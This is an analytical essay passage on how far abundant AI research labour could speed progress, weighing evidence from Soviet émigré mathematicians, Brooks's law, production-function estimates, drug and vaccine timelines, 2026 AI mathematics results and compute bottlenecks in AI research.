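
Mathematics needs little equipment, so on the labour-scaling model it should benefit from new arrivals even more readily than chemistry. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. They joined 29,392 American mathematicians and published an average of 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

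Decades of isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialise in different fields. In the 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare two groups of Americans, those whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics and those whose work did not. They used careers up to 1991 to predict how many papers each group would publish per year from 1992 to 1999.

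| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in between | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

If the émigrés' work had simply added to the Americans', the total would have been about 9,850. If something other than labour limited output, it would have stayed near 9,480. The actual total was slightly below 9,480, by a margin that could easily be chance, but too far below 9,850 for chance to be a likely explanation.

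The Soviet visitors brought useful ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he asked one of them for help. But American universities had about as many posts as before. Their mathematics departments that award PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle in, and all refused. Journal space was also limited. American mathematicians who worked in the Soviets' specialities, especially the younger ones, moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing.

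The study counts papers, so it could miss an improvement in quality. Citations were slightly above the prediction once the émigrés' papers were included, but again the difference could be chance. The totals also leave out everyone who began publishing in 1990 or later. This omission matters more, because newcomers produced the gain in chemistry. Borjas and Doran did look at students. Those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others. But only 3 per cent of students had one, and students of Americans in the Soviet specialities published less, so the estimated net effect was slightly negative.

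### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

Established researchers gained nothing in either case, but the cases differed in how easily new researchers could join the field. The Patent Office doesn't limit how many patents it grants, and a chemical company can hire more inventors whenever it expects them to pay for themselves. The chemistry study also covers nearly four decades after 1933, long enough for new researchers to train and for companies to build laboratories. Academic mathematicians, by contrast, depended on a fixed number of university posts, and federal funding for mathematics at universities fell slightly during the 1990s.

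A forecaster who looked only at experiments would have been wrong about both fields, because the one that needed laboratories grew, while the one that needed little more than paper ran into a bottleneck.

AI systems would avoid only part of the mathematicians' problem. They do not need salaries or professorships, but Borjas and Doran suggest that new results become part of a field only when its leading researchers spend time absorbing them, and that time is scarce no matter how many theorems are proved.

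### Adding people to one project

Adding people to a single project can reduce its output. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now known as Brooks's law. The formulas in the previous section don't allow for this, because in all of them extra labour either helps or has no effect.

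Brooks gave several reasons. New people have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Somebody has to divide the tasks again. Some tasks have to happen in order. And the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. 10 people form 45 pairs, 20 form 190, and 100 form 4,950.

Suppose everyone spends 1 per cent of their time keeping in touch with each colleague. A team of 10 loses 9 per cent of its time and does the work of about 9 people. A team of 50 loses 49 per cent and does the work of 25 or 26. A team of 100 loses 99 per cent and does the work of one person.

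Organisation can prevent most of this loss. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, they do the work of 90 people. This works only if the project divides into ten fairly separate parts. Brooks recommended small teams, each built around one skilled programmer. He called his law an outrageous oversimplification and based it on experience rather than a statistical study. The law also concerns projects that are already late.

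AI copies would avoid some of these problems. A copy of a system already working on the project can start with everything the original knows, so nobody has to train it. Copies can also give each other complete records of their work. Thinking faster does not help by itself, though, because a copy that reads messages and does everything else 30 times faster still spends the same share of its time on messages. A person or an AI system also has to combine the copies' work.

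Economists apply a similar idea, called "stepping on toes", to whole fields. When more researchers work at once, some duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models this by raising research effort to the power 0.75, a value from Bloom and colleagues. With that exponent, 100 times as many researchers get as much done as the original researchers would if they worked about 32 times as fast. In the 900-fold scenario, each researcher's 30 copies then count as about 13, and the labour multiplier is about 385, well above the 150 used earlier for illustration.

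The exponent of 0.75 is an assumption, since historical data don't clearly show whether progress slowed because researchers duplicated work or because the problems got harder. The paper cites a study by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability as research expanded. Extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first, so the right exponent for them could be closer to 1, though the copies' lack of variety could lower it.

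### From a share of spending to an exponent

The remaining evidence comes from data on research spending. *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a set of tables from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), covers $692 billion of research that companies carried out in 2022. Salaries, benefits, stock-based pay and temporary staff made up 68 per cent of that total. The share was 80 per cent in software publishing and 54 per cent in pharmaceuticals. For 2021, NCSES reports total labour costs of $418 billion out of $602 billion, or 69 per cent.

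*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure of about 70 per cent to set the weights in a Cobb–Douglas function:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Here C is cognitive labour, and P is physical labour and equipment together. A share of spending can serve as an exponent because a well-run laboratory divides its budget so that an extra dollar achieves as much spent on people as on equipment. If it achieved more spent on people, the laboratory would move money to them until the two were equal. At that point, spending 1 per cent more of the budget on either one buys 1 per cent more research. Hiring 1 per cent more people costs 0.7 per cent of the budget, so it raises output by about 0.7 per cent.

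With P fixed, multiplying cognitive labour by 900 then multiplies research effort by 900^0.7, or 117. But the argument about the budget applies only to small changes from today's mix. The next table compares Cobb–Douglas with two CES formulas that also give labour a weight of 0.7, and so match labour's share of today's spending equally well.

| Increase in labour | Cobb–Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −1 |
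|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 900 times | 117 | 39 | 3.3 |

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, labour's weight stays at 0.7 however abundant labour becomes. If ρ is −1 instead, a tenfold increase in labour would reduce the effect of a further 1 per cent increase from 0.7 per cent to 0.19 per cent. The accounts for 2022 cannot show whether the weight would stay constant or fall.

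The figure of 0.7 also matches cognitive labour only roughly. Companies pay salaries to technicians for handling samples and building prototypes, which AI systems could not replace by thinking. Some spending outside the payroll, such as bought-in analysis, is cognitive work that AI could do. These errors have opposite effects on the figure, and according to the paper there is no clear reason to lower the exponent.

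Even with Cobb–Douglas, physical inputs matter a lot. The paper calculates that if cognitive labour were the only input, a century of progress in a decade would take about a 620-fold rise in research effort. Effort would jump 21.5-fold at once, to make progress ten times as fast after allowing for duplication, and then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep that pace as problems became harder. If cognitive labour has an exponent of 0.7 and physical inputs don't grow, it must instead jump 80-fold and then grow by 57 per cent a year, a rise of about 7,400-fold over the decade. The paper allows for a 10,000-fold rise and predicts that AI will provide far more, so its conclusion still holds after this correction. It would not hold if ρ were strongly negative, because output would then reach a ceiling.

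### How far the record reaches

A forecaster choosing between the models would want a case in which cognitive labour grew enormously while equipment stayed the same. The historical cases are either large increases in both or small increases in labour alone. Chip research rose 18-fold, but this took more than four decades and the figure includes equipment. The Soviet mathematicians wrote only 4 per cent of the papers in the American total. The largest inflows relative to a country's existing mathematicians were to Sweden and Israel, where Borjas and Doran estimate that the émigrés added 17 and 10 per cent respectively, weighted by citations.

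The 18-fold increase in the chip record is just over four doublings, and the 900-fold increase in the AI scenario is nearly ten. Extending the chip record to the AI scenario requires assuming that the formula holds for more than five further doublings, even when machines no longer increase along with labour.

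## Estimating the limit set by experiments in mathematics, biology and medicine

A forecaster can also estimate the limit in a particular field without relying on historical cases. They would list the steps that need the physical world, time each one, and ask whether researchers could run it in parallel with others, simulate it, shorten it or skip it. Amdahl's law then gives the largest possible speed-up.

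Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 20 genes makes a cancer resistant to a drug. One round takes 40 days (the durations are invented): 5 to plan, 4 to wait for supplies, 21 to edit the cells and grow enough of them, 7 to treat them with the drug, and 3 to analyse the results. The biologist tests a few genes at a time and uses the results to choose the next few, which takes three rounds, or 120 days.

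If the planning and analysis took no time, the three rounds would take 96 days, a speed-up of 1.25. If the biologist also tested all 20 genes at once, the work would take one round of 32 days, a speed-up of 3.75. If a supplier already sold the edited cells, only 11 days would remain, a speed-up of 11. The limit therefore depends heavily on how far researchers can redesign the work and whether they can pay for 20 sets of cells at once.

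Jones recommends a more exact version of this method for his own model. Researchers would define the result they want, list the tasks that lead to it, and measure which ones AI does more cheaply than people. They would then vary the effort on individual tasks and see how the result changes, to measure how strong the bottlenecks are. He expects enormous gains where nearly every task is cognitive, as in pure mathematics, and modest ones where experiments make up a large share of the work, as in drug development.

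### Mathematics with almost no experiments

Events in 2026 support the first half of that prediction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, and 32 in six months is 64 a year, so by this measure research sped up at least 68-fold. An older estimate, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, leads to a similar figure. It gives notable conjectures a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half remain unproved a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35 of 100 open problems in six months, and 32 is roughly 90 times as many. AI Impacts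 warns that its list is biased because it includes only conjectures that people still remember.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, do not explain the surge.

One of the solved problems shows how much labour AI agents can do in a few days. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth fluid motion can break down, and an internal AI system proved that it can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the system used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The 88 hours may leave out some human thinking. According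 to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Most results need far less. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Within days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

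When research needs no experiments, one advance can also follow another within six weeks, which is how long a single round of experiments takes in many biology laboratories. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in that region lie on a single line.

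This is the best evidence so far for the labour-scaling model. Unlike the Soviet émigrés, AI systems did not have to compete for a fixed number of university posts. However, the evidence concerns famous problems, which AI companies have had good reason to attempt, and nobody has measured a 70-fold speed-up in mathematics as a whole. We also cannot calculate an elasticity from this evidence, because the AI systems were more capable than earlier ones as well as more numerous.

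Other limits may soon replace experiments. At 32 solved every six months, the remaining 68 of the top 100 problems would last about 13 months. Anyone can invent more, but good ones could still run short, because most possible problems, such as finding one particular remote digit of pi, teach nothing, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use yet for any of the 372 results. He has no doubt that uses would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, but understanding them will take time even when a computer has checked the proofs.

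### Laboratories with more ideas than they can test

Scientists who depend on laboratories have gained much less from the same AI systems. Economists at Google, working with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the scientists said AI saves them about seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours, they now do in 33 hours what used to take 40, a labour multiplier of about 1.2. Nearly half of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking what the AI produced. Spending exactly a quarter lowers the multiplier to 1.15.

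Even this small gain has put pressure on later steps. About 44 per cent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards steps such as experiments and data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

These answers fit the bottleneck model, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Just under a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, so most saw some other obstacle as more important. A backlog can also be useful, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year will learn more from the best ten of 100 ideas than from the best ten of 20, if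 it can tell which are best. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, is optimistic that AI can help to rank ideas. But about half of the scientists said that AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, which would make each experiment less informative.

### Sixty years of cheaper tools and dearer drugs

The drug industry offers an unusually long record of what happens when important research tasks become vastly easier. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, from Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

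Over the same period, many of the industry's tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and the cost of testing molecules against a protein later fell tenfold.

Amdahl's law explains why these improvements brought so little. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated that work before human trials accounts for about 32 per cent of the cost of each new drug. If all of that work became free, a company could develop 1.5 times as many drugs for the same money. But Amdahl's law predicts a small gain, and efficiency fell. Scannell and colleagues gave four main reasons:

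- A new drug has to be better than every existing one, including cheap older drugs that already work well. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new pop song would struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' catalogue for nothing.
- Regulators tend to raise safety standards after each scandal and rarely lower them again.
- Companies added staff and money in the hope of beating their rivals, without getting much in return.
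- Companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and relied less on older methods that studied a drug's effects in whole animals or patients.

More cognitive labour would do little about the first two. The fourth raises a serious objection to using this history to forecast the effect of AI. The steps that became cheap do not predict whether a drug will work in patients, so an AI system that improved those predictions might help where cheap sequencing could not.

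An example with invented numbers shows why prediction matters. A company has 1,000 molecules, of which 10 would work in patients. Its laboratory test passes half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones, so 5 good and 99 bad molecules go into human trials, and the company runs about 21 trials for each success. If the test becomes 100 times cheaper, the company can try 100,000 molecules. It finds 500 good ones, but 9,900 bad ones also pass, so each success still takes about 21 trials. If the test instead becomes more accurate and passes only 2 per cent of the bad molecules, each success takes about 5 trials.

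Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled this trade-off mathematically. They used a correlation, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), to measure how well laboratory results match results in patients. In their model, when good molecules are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules.

*Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and rose modestly up to 2018. They suggest that companies had better information about the causes of disease, especially from genetics, and abandoned weak drugs sooner. Cheap sequencing may therefore have helped companies choose what to test, though only several decades after it began. But companies also moved towards rare diseases and cancers, where there are fewer good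 existing drugs to improve on and regulators often accept smaller trials, so better prediction cannot explain the whole rise.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a clear case of rapid design followed by slow testing. Drug trials have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 tests doses in a few hundred, and Phase 3 measures the effect in thousands. The table shows the vaccine's timeline from the day Chinese scientists published the virus's genome to the day the United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use.

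| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Make the first doses and prepare the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Run Phases 1 and 2 until Phase 3 can begin | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Run Phase 3 until the main result | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Obtain authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The two days leave out the years that researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had already spent working on this type of vaccine and on the spike proteins of related viruses. An AI system might have shortened those years, but they too included a lot of laboratory work.

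Overlapping the trials saved far more time. Volunteers in Phases 1 and 2 each had about 394 days of check-ups, and those in Phase 3 were due to have check-ups for two years after their second dose. If Moderna had finished each phase before starting the next, and the regulator had waited for all the check-ups, the three phases would have taken about 1,550 days instead of 259. The whole project would have taken nearly four and a half years, so overlapping the phases and acting on early results made it 4.8 times as fast. That figure is a little high, because developers often start a new phase before all the check-ups from the last one are complete.

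The time savings came mainly from money and volunteers. The US government paid for 100 million doses in August, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so factories could start production during Phase 3. Moderna gave 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for enough of them to catch Covid. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had caught it, which gives an effectiveness of 94 per cent. If infections had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long.

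Researchers could have skipped that wait by deliberately infecting volunteers, but this would have raised ethical objections, and such a trial would have been too small to reveal rare side effects. Even with unlimited volunteers, each person needed 28 days between doses, and the regulator wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety checks afterwards. Phase 3 took 126 days and could hardly have taken less than 90.

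### A drug designed with AI

Trials of treatments for chronic diseases are harder to shorten. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule, which the company says took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received the drug on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

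That adds up to between ten and eleven years. If the design had taken no time, the drug would arrive about 1.2 times as fast. If the design would have taken four and a half years by conventional methods, AI has already saved three years and made the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

Biology accounts for only part of the remaining time. Five and a half years passed between choosing the molecule and starting Phase 3, yet the patients in the main Phase 2 trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Preparing applications, raising money, recruiting patients and deciding what to do next took up much of the rest. AI could speed up some of this work, and richer or more determined backers could speed up more. Phase 3 is harder to shorten because trials for this disease usually follow each patient's breathing for a year.

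### Whether better thinking means fewer experiments

Defenders of the labour-scaling model can accept all these timings and reply that researchers with better ideas would need fewer experiments. qbilius argues in *Research planner for biology* that poor planning and troubleshooting hold up biology more than manual work does. A fast liquid-handling robot doesn't help if the experiment's design is flawed.

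José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) states that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. The team would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it, but could have skipped many that led nowhere.

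Co-Scientist has also chosen drugs to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He picked two from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. If two of the five drugs were going to work, chance alone would have put both in Co-Scientist's group 30 per cent of the time. Success in liver cells is also weak evidence that a drug will work in patients, the stage at which drug development has usually failed.

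Clinical trials provide stronger evidence for the benefits of using genetics in drug discovery than for those of using AI. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Choosing better targets can therefore raise the success rate substantially. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of molecules discovered with AI had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate of about half. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works, around 40 per cent had passed, compared with a usual rate of just under 30 per cent. That result came from only about ten drugs, so the difference could easily be chance. These figures suggest that AI had become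 good at designing safe molecules, but it was unclear whether it had become better at choosing their targets.

A better target can also make the trial smaller. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. This supports Amodei's claim that trials are long largely because most drugs barely work. A smaller trial takes less time to recruit, but each patient must still take the drug for a year.

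Simulation can replace some experiments. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, which used to take months or years of laboratory work. Yet Jones notes that it has not made drug design as a whole much faster, because a protein's shape is only one of many things a drug developer needs to know. Predicting what a whole cell will do is much harder. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared several AI models that predict how switching genes on or off changes the activity of other genes, and none did better than very simple formulas. Newer models may improve on this, but laboratories must first collect data from many more cells. This is why Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that Amodei's forecast for biology requires both faster experiments and better data.

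Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments chosen by an AI system, could supply some of that data. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the model GPT-5 tried to lower the cost of making proteins with cell contents instead of living cells. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 per cent. Each round covered about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could handle, but there were only six chances to learn from the results. Automation helped much more with running experiments in parallel than with running them one after another.

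The speed of biological processes limits how short a round of experiments can be. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts these processes at hours to days, and experiments on animals take far longer. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that researchers can so far automate some chemistry experiments but little else, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, accepts that they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. It wants governments to pay for shared laboratories of this kind, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them.

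### Putting the replies into a drug timeline

A forecaster can test how much these replies matter by assuming most of them succeed. The industry group BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, found that drugs spent an average of 9.2 years in the three phases of trials and 1.3 years awaiting a regulator's decision. The table adds an assumed five years for discovery and animal tests. In the second column, AI cuts those five years to one. In the third, developers also overlap the trials and remove the idle time between them, so the three phases take three years.

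| Stage | Years now | With faster discovery | With overlapping trials too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials | 9.2 | 9.2 | 3 |
| Regulator's decision | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 15.5 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The number of new drugs could rise by more than 2.9 times. According to BIO, about 8 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. If better targets doubled the success rate in Phase 2, that would rise to about 16 per cent. If hospitals kept as many drugs in trials at once as they do now, shorter trials would let them test three times as many each year. Together, these changes would increase annual approvals about sixfold. For a tenfold increase, hospitals would have to run about 1.6 times as many trials at once, and they might struggle to find enough patients, because shorter trials already require faster recruitment.

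Even on these generous assumptions, the first drugs that AI discovered from scratch would take more than five years to arrive. Any gain before then would have to come from drugs already in development. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years is therefore much more plausible for medicine over ten years than over five. Health may also improve more slowly than the number of drugs suggests. As Jones points out, people depend on many organs, so living much longer would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions at the same time.

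## Estimating the limit set by computing power in AI research

AI researchers have to wait for computers rather than for cells to grow or patients to recover, because they usually test whether an idea improves a model by training one with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. The other 90 per cent was experiment compute, in the broad sense of any training that did not directly produce a released model.

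### From idea to verdict

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so researchers try ideas on much smaller models first. A team with a new method for handling long documents might train two small models, one with the method and one without, using a ten-thousandth of the computing power planned for the final run. It would then repeat the comparison at a thousandth and at a hundredth, each time working out how much computing power the method saves.

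If the savings from one change are 20, 12 and 5 per cent in successively larger tests (the figures are invented), the change will probably do harm at full size, and the team drops it. If the savings from another are 3, 6 and 10 per cent, the team has found something valuable, but it would have picked the first change if it had judged by the smallest test alone.

The AI researcher Sholto Douglas described this process in an interview that a reader quotes in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025). Douglas said that researchers have long lists of ideas, and that the hard parts are choosing between them and understanding why one failed. Changes that help small models can hurt large ones, so a company has to keep training big models to check that its research is still on course. The reader guesses, without inside knowledge, that companies usually test a new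 method at a hundredth of the final size or larger before they adopt it.

In a hypothetical budget, a team tests 300 ideas at a ten-thousandth of full size, the best 30 at a thousandth, and the best 10 at a hundredth. These tests use 16 per cent as much computing power as the final run, and the last ten account for more than 60 per cent of that. If AI supplied 900 times as many ideas, the first round alone would use as much computing power as 27 final runs. The team would do better to have the AI choose 300 ideas more carefully.

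### What five AI researchers expected

Most of the researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that the main constraint in the 900-fold scenario would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another said that the copies could improve many things, such as model designs, training data and training settings, but that testing each one would still take computing power.

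Their estimates varied widely. In the right-hand column, "3 years' worth" means the progress that would normally take three years.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one large project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth, rising to 3 for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, falling to about 3 for 10 years' worth |
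| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, rising to between 5 and 10 for 10 years' worth |

For the shortest period each researcher considered, the median answer is 3.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.56 in the CES formula with equal weights and 900 times the labour. The lowest answer, 1.5, corresponds to −1.7, and the highest, 20, to −0.07. The five researchers therefore disagreed at least as much as economists do about the rest of the economy.

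Much of the disagreement was about small experiments. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, while Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5 per cent. Small experiments take longer to code than to run, so abundant labour would allow many more of them. But they are useful only if the results carry over to large models. One interviewee said, for example, that training a model on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

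The interviewees also suggested ways around the shortage of chips. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a special task, takes little computing power, as does finding better prompts. The copies could write high-quality training data for their successors, or earn money to buy more chips. One researcher thought a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing experiments better could help a lot, but another said competent people already choose nearly as well as the noisy data allow.

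These are guesses by five people the interviewers found through their own contacts. The interviewers think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI companies' purchases rather than researchers' expectations. Over the past decade, computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have bought far more computing power per employee as a result. If companies need the two in roughly fixed proportions, computing power per employee should barely have changed.

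The two economists collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of computing power. Each company has its own constant, to allow for lasting differences between them. The slope, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 1 and pay rises tenfold relative to the price of computing power, companies use ten times as much computing power per employee.

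The estimate was 2.58, which means labour and computing power replace each other very easily. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, 900 times the labour would then make research about 300 times as fast.

But a fixed amount of computing power allows fewer meaningful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, 900 times the labour would not speed up research at all without more experiments.

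A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Over several years, pay stays the same, computing power becomes 10 times cheaper, and a company increases its research compute per employee 100-fold. Its largest training run grows 200-fold. In the first version, which counts units of computing power, σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. The second version counts near-frontier experiments. Each now costs 20 times as much, and the company can run half as many per employee. Because a 20-fold rise in price has only halved the quantity, σ is about 0.23.

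Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of σ. This is important evidence for the second version, because the estimate should not have changed if the first were correct. Even after allowing for errors in the data, the top of the 95 per cent range for the second estimate is only about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6 with equal weights.

But the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which defines experiments more broadly, implies nine times as much rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies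 knows whether it did.

The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version because it implies that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which would automatically have given a σ of 0 if staff numbers had varied at random. The economists warn that this estimate could be badly wrong, and the near-zero result comes at least partly from assuming a fixed ratio.

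The pay data are patchy too. DeepMind's accounts cover 2014 to 2023, but OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40 per cent of total pay. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. But the estimates using only DeepMind's data, which have the best pay figures, are 2.30 and −0.01, so poor pay data probably do not explain the gap between the two versions.

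How the price of computing power is calculated matters more. When the economists used a different calculation, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The lower estimate is close to Cobb–Douglas and implies that 900 times the labour would make research about 15 times as fast. The evidence for very easy substitution is therefore fragile, even if experiments of every size count equally.

Later work has not resolved the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves a full account of its role to future research. The question is hard to settle partly because staff numbers at leading companies recently grew two- to threefold a year while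 the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so the ratio between them changed little. AI labour may change that ratio more, since the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

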